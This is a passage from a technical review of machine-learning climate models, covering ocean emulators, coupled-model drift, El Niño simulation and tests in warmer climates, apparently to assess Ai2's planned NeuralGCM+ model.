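Radiation is probably the hardest gap to fill. Most of the sunlight that warms the sea passes through the air without warming it, so air temperature gives little information about how much sunlight reaches the sea. Evaporation could also be wrong, because NeuralGCM's rain version calculates it as whatever is left over in the water budget. Evaporating one millimetre of water a day takes about 29 watts per square metre, so a rain error of 0.1 millimetres a day would make the ocean wrongly gain or lose about three watts per square metre.

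### How a small error becomes drift

The well-mixed layer at the top of the ocean is often around 50 metres deep. If the atmosphere model constantly sent one watt per square metre too much heat into the ocean, this layer would warm by about 0.15 °C a year according to the slab-ocean equation given earlier, or 1.5 °C in ten years, assuming nothing else changed in response.

In practice, a warmer sea loses more heat. If each degree of warming made the planet lose an extra 1.2 watts per square metre, an imbalance of one watt per square metre would warm the surface layer by about 0.8 °C (1/1.2) before the warming stopped, most of it within a decade. A real ocean also passes heat downward. Spread over the ocean's average depth of 3,700 metres, the same imbalance warms the water by only 0.002 °C a year, but the warming can continue for centuries. This artificial warming is also hard to distinguish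 from real warming, since the ocean has been gaining roughly one watt per square metre in recent decades.

An AMIP run would hide this drift. In the 1990s, many modelling groups suppressed drift in their coupled models by adding fixed corrections to the heat and water at each location. The corrections kept the simulated climate close to the present one, but they might not have been right for a warmer climate.

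### Samudra and the missing heat

Dheeshjith, Subel and colleagues (2024) trained Samudra, a neural network that imitates OM4, the ocean model of the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL). Samudra covers the full depth of the ocean in 19 layers. It stores temperature, salinity and two components of the current for each layer, plus sea level, for a total of 77 numbers per column of water. It advances five days at a time, using wind stress and heat supplied from outside.

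The team trained it on data from 1975 to 2014 and tested it on the following eight years. It reproduced the average temperature at each depth well, followed the observed El Niños, and ran for 400 simulated years without breaking down. But it underestimated the slow temperature trends at most depths by 20 to 50%. When Dheeshjith and colleagues added extra heat evenly over the whole surface, the heat collected in plausible places, such as the Southern Ocean, but the ocean as a whole warmed too little. Some of the heat disappeared, and nothing in the network's design prevented this.

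One attempted fix was to also give Samudra the total heat received so far. That version got the warming right but became unstable after about 50 years of climate change. Training the network to predict changes instead of whole states had a similar result. No version both followed the trends and stayed stable for centuries. This is a serious weakness for a 50-year projection, because how quickly the ocean takes up heat largely determines how fast the surface warms.

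Samudra's other main fault was in the deep ocean, where patterns from the currents leaked into the temperature and produced false bands. Yuan, Rusak and colleagues (2026), in *Samudra 2*, traced this partly to the way the network was learning. Temperatures in the deep ocean hardly change, so errors there add almost nothing to an ordinary squared-error loss. Their new loss is

L = Σ_c λ_c · (x̂_c − x_c)²

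where x̂ is the prediction, x the correct value and c one variable at one depth. The weight λ_c is a running average of one divided by the recent squared error, so variables with small errors count for more. The largest weight can be at most 20 times the smallest. The team also gave the network more capacity.

To measure the improvement, Yuan and colleagues compared the global average temperature with OM4's over eight years, using

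R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance)

A perfect match scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. In the top 700 metres the score rose from 0.56 to 0.87. Below 2,000 metres it rose from −111 to −16, and a version with a finer grid reached −10, which is still much worse than always predicting the average. Real temperatures at that depth vary by only about a thousandth of a degree, so even a tiny error gives a very low score. Yuan and colleagues removed long-term trends before calculating these figures, so the scores don't measure whether Samudra 2 takes up heat at the right rate.

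### DLESyM's simple ocean

The first long runs of a fully learned coupled model used a much simpler ocean. *A Deep Learning Earth System Model* (Cresswell-Clay, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the model, DLESyM, whose ocean component simulates only sea surface temperature. Its atmosphere and ocean exchange information every four days. The ocean network receives wind speed, air pressure and the infrared radiation leaving the planet, but not air temperature. The sea mostly controls the temperature of the air just above it, and a network given both temperatures could wrongly learn that the air controls the sea.

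The team trained DLESyM on ERA5 and satellite observations, so it doesn't copy a climate model's errors directly. It simulated 1,000 years with negligible drift, even though its two networks were trained separately. Other researchers later ran it 200 times, and *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) reports that about 14% of those runs became unstable within 90 years. If the failure rate is constant, fewer than one run in five would last 1,000 years.

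DLESyM includes no greenhouse gas forcing and simulates only the present climate. Its ocean also cannot store heat below the surface, so its lack of drift is weak evidence that such a design could simulate gradual warming. Its successor, *DLESyM-Ocean* (2026), adds the upper ocean, sea ice and random variation, but still simulates present-day conditions.

### SamudrACE and its three-year El Niño

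SamudrACE joins ACE2 to Samudra, which Duncan and colleagues extended to predict sea ice. They trained and tested it on a 200-year simulation by GFDL's coupled model CM4, with greenhouse gases fixed at pre-industrial levels. They used the first 155 years for training, the next 5 for choosing between versions, and the last 40 for testing.

Duncan and colleagues first trained each half alone, with correct inputs from CM4. When they connected the halves, the typical error in average surface temperature was 2.27 °C. Retraining the ocean while it was connected to the atmosphere, in 20-day runs, reduced this to 0.36 °C. A final round of training adjusted both halves. The team later found that much of the initial error came from a small inconsistency in how they had aligned the five-day averages of ocean and atmosphere data.

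The finished model ran stably for centuries and generated its own El Niños, but they were too regular. El Niños tend to come about every three years in both SamudrACE and CM4, but too much of SamudrACE's variation was in cycles of two to four years and too little in longer ones. The state of the Pacific predicted its state 36 months later unrealistically well. La Niñas were too weak, and the coldest was only 1.6 °C below average, compared with 2.4 °C in CM4. Some decades had hardly any El Niño activity.

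In tests of the ocean network alone, most errors in the average climate stopped shrinking after about 80 years of training data, but its simulation of El Niño kept improving between 80 and 160 years. ERA5 goes back only to 1940, so a network that had to learn El Niño from the historical record would have about half as much data as the 160 years used in those tests. NeuralGCM+ may be less affected if it relies more on equations.

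Duncan and colleagues don't expect SamudrACE to cope with rising carbon dioxide, because it learned from a climate in which the gas never changed.

### FloeNet and the mass of sea ice

Sea ice reflects sunlight and insulates the water beneath it, so an error in its extent affects both the air and the ocean. SamudrACE updates its ice only every five days. *FloeNet* (Gregory, Bushuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate emulator with a six-hour step. In the paper's tests, a five-day step represented the ice's variations and trends poorly.

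FloeNet predicts how much ice each location gains by freezing, loses by melting and receives or loses as ice drifts. The new mass must equal the old mass plus the sum of these:

m(t + Δt) = m(t) + Δt × (growth + melt + transport)

where melt is negative. If a square metre has 900 kilograms of ice, gains 3 by freezing and loses 5 by drifting, it must end up with 898. The program replaces whatever mass the network predicted with this figure.

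Gregory and colleagues trained FloeNet on data from a simulation of 1969 to 2005. They then tested it for 140 years in a preindustrial climate and for another 140 with carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year to four times its starting level. They compared it with a similar network that predicted the ice directly and wasn't built to conserve mass.

| Test | FloeNet | Network without the mass rule |
|---|---|---|
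| Error in average Arctic ice volume, 2006–2022 | +40 km³ | +1,175 km³ |
| Same, preindustrial climate | +2,645 km³ | +3,470 km³ |
| Same, rising carbon dioxide | +1,389 km³ | +2,616 km³ |
| Rate of Arctic ice loss, rising carbon dioxide | 21% too fast | 28% too fast |

FloeNet was better in every test, and the results are encouraging because it had been trained on neither climate. But its advantage was much smaller outside the present climate. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the mass rule, because the two networks predicted different quantities. FloeNet doesn't conserve energy, and Gregory and colleagues think this could explain why its ice is too thick, since the network could form more ice than the heat loss allows.

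In these tests, FloeNet also received the correct air and ocean conditions from CM4. The team wrote FloeNet in Ai2's software so that it could become part of SamudrACE, but the published tests do not include a coupled run.

### Adding randomness to a coupled emulator

*Stochastic Emulation of a Fully Coupled Preindustrial E3SMv3 Simulation* (Wu, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) applies the SamudrACE design to the US Department of Energy's climate model. The researchers trained and validated the emulator on a 105-year segment of a preindustrial run and compared it with 400 other years. The main change was to add random input to the atmosphere component, so that the weather reaching the ocean is less predictable.

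To test whether the randomness helped, the team trained two emulators with it and two without, each from different starting weights. One of the emulators without randomness settled into a nearly periodic El Niño, worse than SamudrACE's. Both emulators with randomness produced irregular El Niños much closer to the original model's, though the one the team analysed most closely underestimated the variation at periods of 1.5 to 2 years by up to 50%. The evidence that randomness helps is only suggestive, because there were just two emulators of each kind, but it fits what happened in SamudrACE.

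The faulty emulator's average climate did not reveal the fault. Its typical error in average surface temperature was 0.66 °C, compared with 0.67 °C for the other emulator without randomness. A team that chose its coupled model by average climate alone could easily pick one with an unrealistic El Niño.

Sea ice remained a problem. In the Nordic Seas, the typical error in average sea surface temperature was 0.15 °C when the ocean emulator was given the correct atmospheric conditions, and 2.1 °C after coupling. In a coupled model, a slightly misplaced ice edge gives the air above it the wrong amount of heat. This changes the winds and temperatures, which can push the ice edge further out of place. Continually supplying the correct atmosphere limits this error, so an ocean or ice model that does well on its own may not do well when coupled.

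### A learned atmosphere on a conventional ocean

Ai2 could also keep an ocean model that solves physical equations. In *ACE2-NEMO*, Antonio, Strommen and colleagues (2026) connected ACE2, without retraining it, to NEMO, a conventional ocean model that many European climate centres use. They suggest NeuralGCM as another candidate for this kind of coupling, and their work is probably the closest guide to what it would involve.

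Their version of ACE2 didn't supply wind stress, evaporation or snowfall. They calculated the first two from standard formulas and treated precipitation as snow wherever the air was below freezing. Over ice, for example, the heat passing from air to surface is

H = ρ·C·c·(T_air − T_ice)·U

where ρ is the density of air, C a transfer coefficient of 0.0014, c the heat capacity of air and U the wind speed relative to the ice. With a wind of 10 metres per second, each degree of difference transfers about 17 watts per square metre.

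The first coupled runs drifted badly, with sea level falling and the volume of sea ice growing. Part of the cause was an imbalance in fresh water that lowered the sea by about a metre a year, or 2.7 millimetres a day, close to the planet's average rainfall. Antonio and colleagues corrected it by forcing the global total to balance at every step. Some drift remained because ACE2's heat flowed from the colder side to the warmer one over much of the ice. They fixed this by replacing ACE2's heat flow with the formula above. They also had to switch off the heat reaching some coastal ice, which had grown thick enough to crash the model.

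After these repairs, the model ran for at least 100 years with a realistic average climate, but its El Niño was so weak that the fluctuations looked like random noise. ACE2's winds responded too little to temperature differences across the Pacific, so warm water did not weaken the trade winds enough to keep an El Niño growing. SamudrACE's winds responded realistically, and Antonio and colleagues suggest that training its atmosphere and ocean components together may be the reason.

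In runs with historical carbon dioxide, global air temperature rose realistically until about 1980. The simulated sea surface then began to cool, while the real one warmed. ACE2 let too little sunlight reach the water, and NEMO's equations could not make up for the error. This was perhaps because ACE2 exaggerated changes in clouds or had no information about aerosols. The ocean had also started about 1 °C too warm, which may have contributed to the cooling.

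### Which kind of ocean

The best argument for a conventional ocean model is heat uptake. The model's equations conserve heat and salt, so extra heat can't vanish as it does in Samudra, and they still apply in a climate nobody has observed. Measurements of the deep ocean are also too sparse to train a network well. High-quality measurements of the Atlantic circulation, for example, began only in 2004. A conventional model still has parameterizations, particularly for eddies too small for its grid, and these can be wrong.

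An ocean emulator needs far less computing than a conventional ocean model, which matters because NEMO took most of the running time in ACE2-NEMO. It also suits NeuralGCM's online training because it is differentiable, unlike most conventional ocean models. But an emulator of OM4 or another ocean model would reproduce that model's errors, and so far none of these emulators has combined the right heat uptake with long-term stability.

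One compromise between the two is to keep the ocean's equations and use machine learning only for eddies and other small processes, much as NeuralGCM does for the atmosphere. Yuan and colleagues describe a growing body of such work. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's Data-Driven Forecasting System AIFS* (Hahner, Zampieri and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a single network trained to predict the atmosphere, surface ocean, waves and sea ice together, with no coupler. For most of the marine variables, its forecasts were about as accurate as those from ECMWF's physical models with a lead time one day shorter. The forecasts cover only days, though, and the network leaves out the deep ocean.

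For simulations of a warming climate, the evidence favours keeping an ocean model based on physical equations, at least until an emulator can simulate heat uptake correctly. The atmosphere model would still need to be trained or tested while coupled to the ocean model, given ACE2-NEMO's problems simulating El Niño.

### What Ai2 plans

Ai2 has not named an ocean model for NeuralGCM+. In its announcement, it mentions only "an ocean and sea-ice model", which could be conventional, learned or a mixture. Ai2 has experience with emulators of ocean and ice, but it has not said it will use them here.

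Ai2 has set two goals for the coupled model. One is to run stably for decades, although Ai2 gives no target for how many runs should finish or how much drift it would accept. The other is to beat conventional models on regional temperature and rainfall over the past 50 years.

The regional goal will be harder to reach than NeuralGCM's earlier results suggest, because those runs were given the correct sea temperatures. In a coupled run, errors in clouds or winds will change the sea, which will in turn change the rain. The fair comparison is with conventional models that also calculate their own ocean. Those models have larger errors than they do with a prescribed ocean, so NeuralGCM+ would have more room to improve on them.

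Fifty years is also a short time for judging how well a model simulates El Niño and the rainfall that depends on it. In the Department of Energy's model, the strength of El Niño, measured as spectral power, varied by about a factor of four between 40-year periods, even though the forcings were constant. NeuralGCM+ could differ from the observed record by chance, so Ai2 would need an ensemble to tell whether it had. If the atmospheric component is also trained on ERA5, its training data will include much of the test period. Ai2 has not said whether it will exclude any of those 50 years from training.

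## Tests in warmer climates and the case for adding more physics

Even if the ocean in NeuralGCM+ warms realistically, the atmosphere above it must also respond correctly. The model will have to simulate air over seas warmer than any in its training data, which Ai2 treats as a separate task from the coupling.

### Why a hybrid might cope with warming

The argument for the hybrid is that the equations in its dynamical core hold in any climate, and that its neural network is trained on a great variety of columns of air. If a patch of sea warms from 20 to 24 °C, for example, the training data already include many columns over 24 °C water. Beucler and colleagues make a similar argument about snow. Its depth and brightness depend on temperature, humidity and precipitation, and today's range of latitudes and altitudes plausibly covers the conditions of a warmer world.

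The limits of the argument are easier to see in symbols. Suppose the correct heating of a column is

y = f(x, c)

where x is the state of the column and c is the concentration of carbon dioxide. Warming changes how often each x occurs. The network can handle that if its training data included similar columns, but the warmest open sea today is about 30 °C, and a sea at 34 °C would have no present-day counterpart. Carbon dioxide causes a different problem, because it changes the correct answer for the same x. NeuralGCM does not have c as an input, so no variety of present-day columns can teach it that effect.

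### How the atmosphere should respond to a warmer sea

The usual test adds the same number of degrees to every sea surface temperature and leaves carbon dioxide and sea ice unchanged. It is easy to set up, the atmosphere adjusts quickly, and physical models agree on much of the result. It tests how a model responds to atmospheric columns unlike those in its training data, but not how it responds to carbon dioxide.

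In physical models, land warms more than the sea, even though the modeller warms only the sea. Winds keep the air several kilometres up at a similar temperature over land and sea. Moist air rising over the sea cools slowly with height because its vapour releases heat as it condenses. A warmer sea adds vapour, which slows the cooling further. If the sea surface warms by 2 °C, the air aloft might warm by 3 °C. Dry air over land cools with height at the same rate as before, so the ground there has to warm by about 3 °C too.

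Because of the heat from condensation, the air about ten kilometres above the tropics also warms roughly twice as much as the sea. Global rainfall increases by about 3% per degree of warming. The jet streams, the bands of strong westerly wind that steer storms, move toward the poles.

### Runs with the sea 1, 2 and 4 °C warmer

In 2023, Kochkov and colleagues tested the original 2.8° version of NeuralGCM with the sea 1, 2 and 4 °C warmer. They started eight 34-year runs at each level of warming. Six finished at 1 °C, six at 2 °C and four at 4 °C. The warming may not have caused the failures, because at the failure rate of the ordinary 40-year runs, about five out of eight would have lasted 34 years without it.

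The team then compared one run at each level with CESM, a physical model from the National Center for Atmospheric Research. At 1 and 2 °C, NeuralGCM's response was broadly similar to CESM's. The air high above the tropics warmed strongly, the polar regions warmed more than average, and the southern jet shifted as expected. Winds in the tropics, however, changed in the opposite direction. At 4 °C, the whole pattern of temperature and wind looked different, and Kochkov and colleagues considered the results unrealistic.

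The warmer runs also drifted. After 34 years, the run with a 1 °C warmer sea was about 0.25 °C from where it should have been relative to the ordinary run, a quarter of the warming it was meant to simulate. The drift was larger with a 4 °C warmer sea. Yet in the first 40 days after a 4 °C jump in sea temperature, the air adjusted about as quickly as in MIROC6, a Japanese physical model. The error therefore built up slowly, and training on forecasts of a few days is least likely to remove slow errors.

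### What the dynamical core contributes

Zhang and Merlis (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, ran the same test on NeuralGCM's rain version and two models without a dynamical core: ACE2, trained on ERA5, and NVIDIA's cBottle, which generates separate snapshots of the atmosphere to match given sea temperatures instead of stepping forward in time. They warmed the sea by 2 °C and used AM4, GFDL's atmospheric model, as the reference.

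| Response to a sea 2 °C warmer | AM4 | NeuralGCM | ACE2 | cBottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Warms more than the sea | Warms more than the sea | Warms in some places, cools in others | Extra warming too weak |
| Air high above the tropics | Strong warming | Strong warming | Too little warming | Too little warming |
| Stratosphere | Little change | Cools | Little change | Little change |
| High-altitude westerly winds | Strengthen | Strengthen | Mixed | Mixed |
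| Heaviest daily rain in the tropics, per degree | +4.6% | +3.8% | +3.1% | +4.5% |

NeuralGCM was the only AI model to get both the land and the upper air about right. Zhang and Merlis suggest that its dynamical core may be the reason, which makes sense because the extra warming of land depends on winds evening out temperatures aloft. But they note that NeuralGCM's training also differed from that of the other models. ACE2 has no dynamical core, yet versions of it trained on physical simulations of several climates also warm the land more than the sea.

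More surprisingly, all three AI models increased global rainfall by about the right amount. Zhang and Merlis suggest that present-day weather already contains the necessary relationships. Tropical rain becomes heavy once a column of air holds more than about 50 millimetres of water vapour, and this threshold rises in a warmer climate because warm air can hold more vapour. NeuralGCM raised the threshold by about 10 millimetres, the closest of the three to AM4. The AI models generally raised it too little, which produces too much rain, but they also strengthened rain too little in the most humid columns, so the two errors partly cancelled in the global total.

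The pattern of wet and dry regions also changed sensibly in NeuralGCM and ACE2. A simple estimate of the change in precipitation P minus evaporation E is

Δ(P − E) = 0.07 × ΔT × (P − E)

where ΔT is the warming in degrees. If evaporation exceeds rain by 1 millimetre a day somewhere in the subtropics, 2 °C of warming raises the deficit to 1.14 millimetres. Both models roughly followed this rule, and like AM4 they also extended the subtropical dry zones toward the poles. That is encouraging for Ai2's example of the southwestern United States, which lies near the edge of such a zone.

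Zhang and Merlis had to leave NeuralGCM out of one important comparison, because it does not calculate the radiation leaving the top of the atmosphere. In a coupled model, that radiation largely determines how far the planet warms. If F is the heat trapped by extra carbon dioxide and λ is the additional heat the planet loses for each degree of warming, the warming eventually reaches

ΔT = F / λ

With F at four watts per square metre, a λ of 1.2 gives 3.3 °C of warming and a λ of 0.8 gives 5 °C. In cBottle, a warmer sea made the planet gain energy instead of losing it, so in a coupled model warming would have caused further warming. Nobody can yet calculate λ for NeuralGCM.

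### Larger ensembles and the 4 °C case

Because a single run can be misleading, Chen and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with ensembles. Using the rain version with the pressure fix, they made three 36-year runs with the sea 2 °C warmer and three with it 4 °C warmer. They also made 20 one-year runs at each of four levels of warming, using average sea temperatures for the time of year. They used seven CMIP6 models with a 4 °C warmer sea as the reference. In most places the sea's temperature varies by less than 2 °C from year to year, so Chen and colleagues regard 3 and 4 °C of warming as outside the range of NeuralGCM's training data.

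| Warming of the sea | Warming of air near the surface, 36-year NeuralGCM runs | Same, one-year NeuralGCM runs | Same, CMIP6 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | No runs | 1.0 °C | No runs |
| 2 °C | 1.9 °C | 1.9 °C | No runs |
| 3 °C | No runs | 2.7 °C | No runs |
| 4 °C | 3.0 °C | 3.6 °C | 4.2 °C |

When the sea was warmed by 4 °C, the air warmed by 4.2 °C in the conventional models, or 1.05 °C per degree of sea warming. In NeuralGCM's 36-year runs, it warmed by 3.0 °C, or 0.75 °C per degree, more than a quarter less. The first 2 °C of sea warming produced 1.9 °C in the air, and the next 2 °C produced only 1.1 °C. Chen and colleagues conclude that NeuralGCM's warming closely matched the conventional models', but their figure of 0.86 °C per degree averages the 2 and 4 °C runs, so it doesn't show how much worse the 4 °C runs were.

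They attribute the shortfall to the lack of land feedbacks, such as soil drying out. This is probably only part of the explanation, because NeuralGCM has no land model in the 2 °C runs either, and those were nearly right. The sea covers 71% of the globe, so if the air over it had warmed by the full 4 °C, the air over land could have warmed by only about 0.5 °C for the average to be 3.0 °C. Either the air over land hardly warmed or the air over the sea warmed less than the water. The one-year runs came closer to the conventional models, which suggests that some of the error builds up over time, as in the earlier drift, although the two sets of runs also used different sea temperatures.

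With the sea 4 °C warmer, global rainfall rose by about 16% in NeuralGCM and 14% in the conventional models, or 4.1% and 3.4% per degree of sea warming. NeuralGCM produced its extra rain with much less warming of the air, so its rainfall rose by 5.4% for each degree that the air warmed, compared with 3.3% in the conventional models. When vapour condenses into rain it heats the air, which must eventually radiate that heat away. The additional 2.5% of global rainfall in NeuralGCM, relative to the conventional models, releases about two watts per square metre, and NeuralGCM has no radiation calculation that could show where this heat goes.

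NeuralGCM's southern jet moved the wrong way as the climate warmed. In the conventional models, both jets shifted toward the poles by 0.38° of latitude per degree of warming, or about 170 kilometres at 4 °C of warming. NeuralGCM's northern jet showed no clear shift, while its southern jet moved toward the equator by 0.64° per degree of warming, or almost 300 kilometres at 4 °C. The southern jet steers the storms that bring winter rain to places such as central Chile and southwestern Australia, so NeuralGCM could predict more rain there when it should predict less.

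The stratosphere cooled, as it had in Zhang and Merlis's test, although a warmer sea alone should have little effect there. Chen and colleagues think NeuralGCM learned a misleading correlation. In the training data the sea warmed while the lower stratosphere cooled, but rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss caused most of the cooling. If the stratosphere had cooled by 1 °C while the sea warmed by 0.5 °C, a network that receives only the sea temperature could learn to cool the stratosphere by 2 °C for each degree of sea warming. It would then cool the stratosphere by 8 °C above a sea that is 4 °C warmer. Training also checked the stratosphere at only four heights.

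In the tropics, most of the false cooling came from air rising too quickly and expanding. The dynamical core calculates that motion from physical equations, so using physics there did not prevent the error. Correct equations can still produce the wrong winds if the neural network supplies the wrong heating. The combination of physics and a neural network works well for familiar changes. Given the sea temperatures of strong El Niño winters, NeuralGCM reproduced the pattern of rainfall changes with a correlation of 0.91, compared with an average of 0.84 for the conventional models.

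### Eight AI models in the same experiment

In May 2026, Henn and colleagues published the results of the first phase of AIMIP, a comparison of AI models led by Ai2. Six groups submitted eight models. With one partial exception, the groups trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014 and kept 2015 to 2024 for testing. Each group ran its models five times from 1978 to 2024 with historical sea temperatures, and again with the sea 2 °C and 4 °C warmer. Henn and colleagues compared the AI models with GFDL's CM4, a physical model that uses AM4 as its atmosphere.

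Google entered two versions of NeuralGCM. Both calculate the weather on the 2.8° grid, and one, NeuralGCM-HRD, adds a network that converts the results to a 1° grid. Unlike the earlier versions, they were trained on rainfall data from ERA5 instead of satellites. They also predict the air temperature two metres above the ground.

Most of the AI models reproduced the average climate of ERA5 better than CM4 did, though CM4's developers had not tuned it to ERA5. The models differed more in how well they reproduced the warming after 2014, and far more in tests with an artificially warm sea.

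| Model | Developer | Warming in 2015–2024 | Sea temperature input over land | Land when the sea is warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Google Research | More accurate | Learned land values | Warms more than the sea |
| DLESyM | University of Washington and NVIDIA | More accurate | Interpolated from nearby sea | Warms more than the sea |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | ArchesWeather team | More accurate | Fixed average | Warms, but no more than the sea |
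| ACE2.1 | Ai2 | Less accurate | The model's own land temperature | Cools |
| cBottle-1.3 | NVIDIA | Less accurate | Fixed at 290 K (17 °C) | Cools |
| MD-1.5 | University of Maryland | Less accurate | Fixed average | Cools |

The three models that cooled the land also warmed the air over the sea too little. The rain results varied about as much, although most models, like CM4, predicted more rain in the tropical rain belts.

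NeuralGCM did well here, but there was no score for the overall match with CM4, and CM4 is only one model. The ArchesWeather group's own study, *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* (2026), used several physical models as references. The AIMIP result is also hard to reconcile with the weak warming that Chen and colleagues found. The two studies used different versions of NeuralGCM trained on different data, and the change in training may have helped.

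DLESyM has no core and still warmed the land correctly, which counts against the argument that a hybrid needs its core to generalize. However, the sea temperatures each model received may explain the result instead.

### Sea temperatures over land and the missing carbon dioxide

A neural network that takes a map of sea surface temperatures as input needs a value at every point, including points on land. DLESyM's developers fill in the land by interpolating between the seas on either side. When they warmed the sea by 4 °C, they warmed these filled-in values too, so the network received a direct hint that the land should be warmer. DLESyM also receives a map of land and sea, which makes it more likely to ignore the filled-in values but doesn't guarantee that it will.

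The ArchesWeather, cBottle and MD-1.5 teams left the filler values over land unchanged, so their networks received sea temperatures 4 °C warmer beside the usual land values, a contrast that never occurred in training. That could have made the predicted land temperatures too cold. But the ArchesWeather models received this contrast and still predicted warmer land, while ACE2.1, which used no such filler, predicted cooler land. Henn and colleagues conclude that the treatment of land does not fully explain the differences. Training one model with several kinds of filler would help settle the question.

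The rule against using carbon dioxide as an input also complicates the results. The models learned from decades in which carbon dioxide and sea temperature rose together, so they can attribute effects of the gas to the sea. This mistake would produce false cooling of the stratosphere, even though the experiment leaves carbon dioxide unchanged. It doesn't explain why land would cool, since extra carbon dioxide slightly warms the land even when the sea temperature stays the same.

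The rule probably did hurt the historical results of Ai2's own model. Henn and colleagues think ACE2.1 underestimated recent warming because carbon dioxide was not one of its inputs, since a similar version that included it had followed the trend. But the version of ACE2 that Zhang and Merlis tested did have carbon dioxide as an input, and it too cooled parts of the land. Adding the gas as an input is therefore not enough, which agrees with Ai2's experience of separating the effect of carbon dioxide from that of sea temperature in ACE.

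None of these experiments changed carbon dioxide levels. A projection for 2050 has to account for both a warmer sea and more carbon dioxide, so even a perfect result with a warmer sea would be only part of the evidence NeuralGCM+ needs.

### What added physics could repair

Ai2 plans to add "more established physics" to NeuralGCM and then test the model on changes in temperature and rainfall in warmer climates that it was not trained on. It has not said which physics it will add. Kochkov and colleagues wrote in 2023 that physical calculations, such as a radiation scheme, would probably be necessary, along with training on simulations of warmer climates.

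Radiation is the obvious candidate because its physics is well understood. A radiation scheme uses temperature, humidity, clouds and greenhouse gases to calculate how much energy enters and leaves each layer of air. The layer then warms at the rate

dT/dt = g × (F_in − F_out) / (c_p × Δp)

where F_in and F_out are the energy flows in and out, g is gravity, c_p is the heat capacity of air and Δp is the difference in pressure between the bottom and top of the layer. If a layer 100 hectopascals thick emits 10 watts per square metre more than it absorbs, it cools by about 0.8 °C a day.

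With this calculation added, NeuralGCM's equation would become

dx/dt = Φ(x) + R(x, c) + Ψ(x)

where R is the radiation scheme, c is carbon dioxide, and the network Ψ learns only what remains. The effect of the gas would then come from physics instead of a correlation in the historical record. The network would have much less reason to learn that a warm sea cools the stratosphere. The scheme would also calculate the sunlight and infrared radiation that the ocean model needs, and the radiation leaving the planet, so that researchers could finally measure λ.

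Beucler and colleagues recommend restricting where each outside influence can enter a model. Greenhouse gases would act only through radiation, while aerosols would act through both radiation and cloud formation. This is easier in a model that calculates each process separately than in an emulator that predicts the combined effect of all processes over six hours in one step.

Adding a radiation scheme would not settle the hardest question, which is how clouds change as the world warms. The scheme can calculate a cloud's effect on sunlight only after another part of the model has produced the cloud, and in NeuralGCM the network largely controls that step. If the scheme has errors, retraining will teach the network to correct them under present-day conditions, and those corrections may be wrong in a warmer climate. Any scheme Ai2 adds must also be differentiable if the team wants to keep training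 the network through the whole model.

NeuralGCM already corrects the total mass of air and has a water budget for rain, but it doesn't enforce conservation of energy. Enforcing it would tie rainfall to the heat that the air can radiate away, which might correct the excess rain in the 4 °C runs. This would need a radiation scheme to work properly, because without one the largest terms in the energy budget are unknown.

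*CAMulator* (Chapman, Schreck and colleagues, 2025) shows that an AI model can obey such rules and remain stable. Its emulator of a US atmosphere model conserves dry air, water and total energy. But the emulator's outside inputs are sea temperatures and sunlight, so it can conserve energy perfectly and still not respond to carbon dioxide. An energy rule did not correct ACE's response to the gas either.

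A land surface would give NeuralGCM soil that can dry out, snow that can melt and ground that heats up in the sun. Dry soil has little water to evaporate, so more of the sun's energy goes into warming the air. This could strengthen the warming over land and might help with the extreme heat that NeuralGCM underestimated in the Southwest. It is less likely to help NeuralGCM reproduce the drying there, because conventional models that include soil also failed to do so. Ai2 will need some kind of land model anyway if it wants to estimate water supply, which depends on how much rain and melted snow reaches the rivers.

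Ai2's own work is an argument against relying on physics alone. When an earlier version of ACE responded too quickly to carbon dioxide, Clark and colleagues speculated that adding more physics would fix this, but training on more varied simulations eventually did. NeuralGCM+ could learn from the same kind of simulations, but its network would pick up some of the errors of the model that produced them. A physical radiation scheme avoids this for the part of the problem that scientists understand best.

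### A model that keeps more of the physics

The Climate Modeling Alliance (CliMA), led from the California Institute of Technology, has gone further in that direction. Its model calculates radiation explicitly and conserves energy, water and the mass of air. Machine learning handles smaller pieces, such as the mixing of air between a cloud and its surroundings, which strongly affects how clouds respond to warming. According to Beucler and colleagues, the team first trains many of these pieces on very detailed simulations of clouds, then adjusts them inside the global model using observations.

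The main difference from NeuralGCM is what the model learns to match. NeuralGCM's training compares forecasts with the weather of particular days. CliMA fits mostly to climate statistics, such as average cloud cover, which is closer to what a projection has to get right. It does this with a method that needs no derivatives. The team runs an ensemble with different values of an uncertain parameter θ, calculates a statistic G from each run and compares it with the observed value G_obs. In its simplest form, the update is

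θ_new = θ + [ cov(θ, G) / (var(G) + γ) ] × (G_obs − G)

where cov measures how θ and G vary together across the ensemble, var is the variance of G, and γ allows for uncertainty in the observation. Suppose the runs with more mixing have less cloud, and satellites show less cloud than the average run. The formula then increases the mixing.

This approach can use cloud effects too weak to show up in a three-day forecast. But many combinations of parameters may fit the present climate equally well, so CliMA's researchers also estimate the range of plausible values, from which they can calculate a range of future warming. The method is less practical for a network with millions of weights, which is one reason CliMA's learned parts are smaller.

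Developers can combine weather and climate targets when training a model. CliMA's developers also ran forecasts of up to about 40 days, which exposed errors in the stratosphere and in their sea ice setup. Ai2 could train NeuralGCM+ on short forecasts and then adjust a few parameters to match long-term statistics.

CliMA's conservation laws and radiation scheme are good reasons to expect it to handle a warmer world, but this is mainly an argument from its design. The example in Beucler and colleagues' review is a forecast three weeks ahead, not a simulation of a warmer climate. Developers of CliMA and members of Ai2's climate group co-wrote the review, so they are partly assessing their own models.

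### Two requirements for a climate model

In October 2026, Beucler and colleagues set out two minimum requirements for AI in climate modelling. The model must include outside influences such as carbon dioxide explicitly enough for researchers to vary each one separately, and they must test it in conditions beyond its training data, including extremes and imagined histories.

Clouds show why separate control matters. Extra carbon dioxide affects clouds directly, by changing how they exchange infrared radiation, and indirectly, by warming the planet. The historical record mixes these effects. If governments cooled the Earth by reflecting sunlight while carbon dioxide stayed high, only the direct effect would remain at full strength. A model that had learned the two as a single effect would get this climate wrong.

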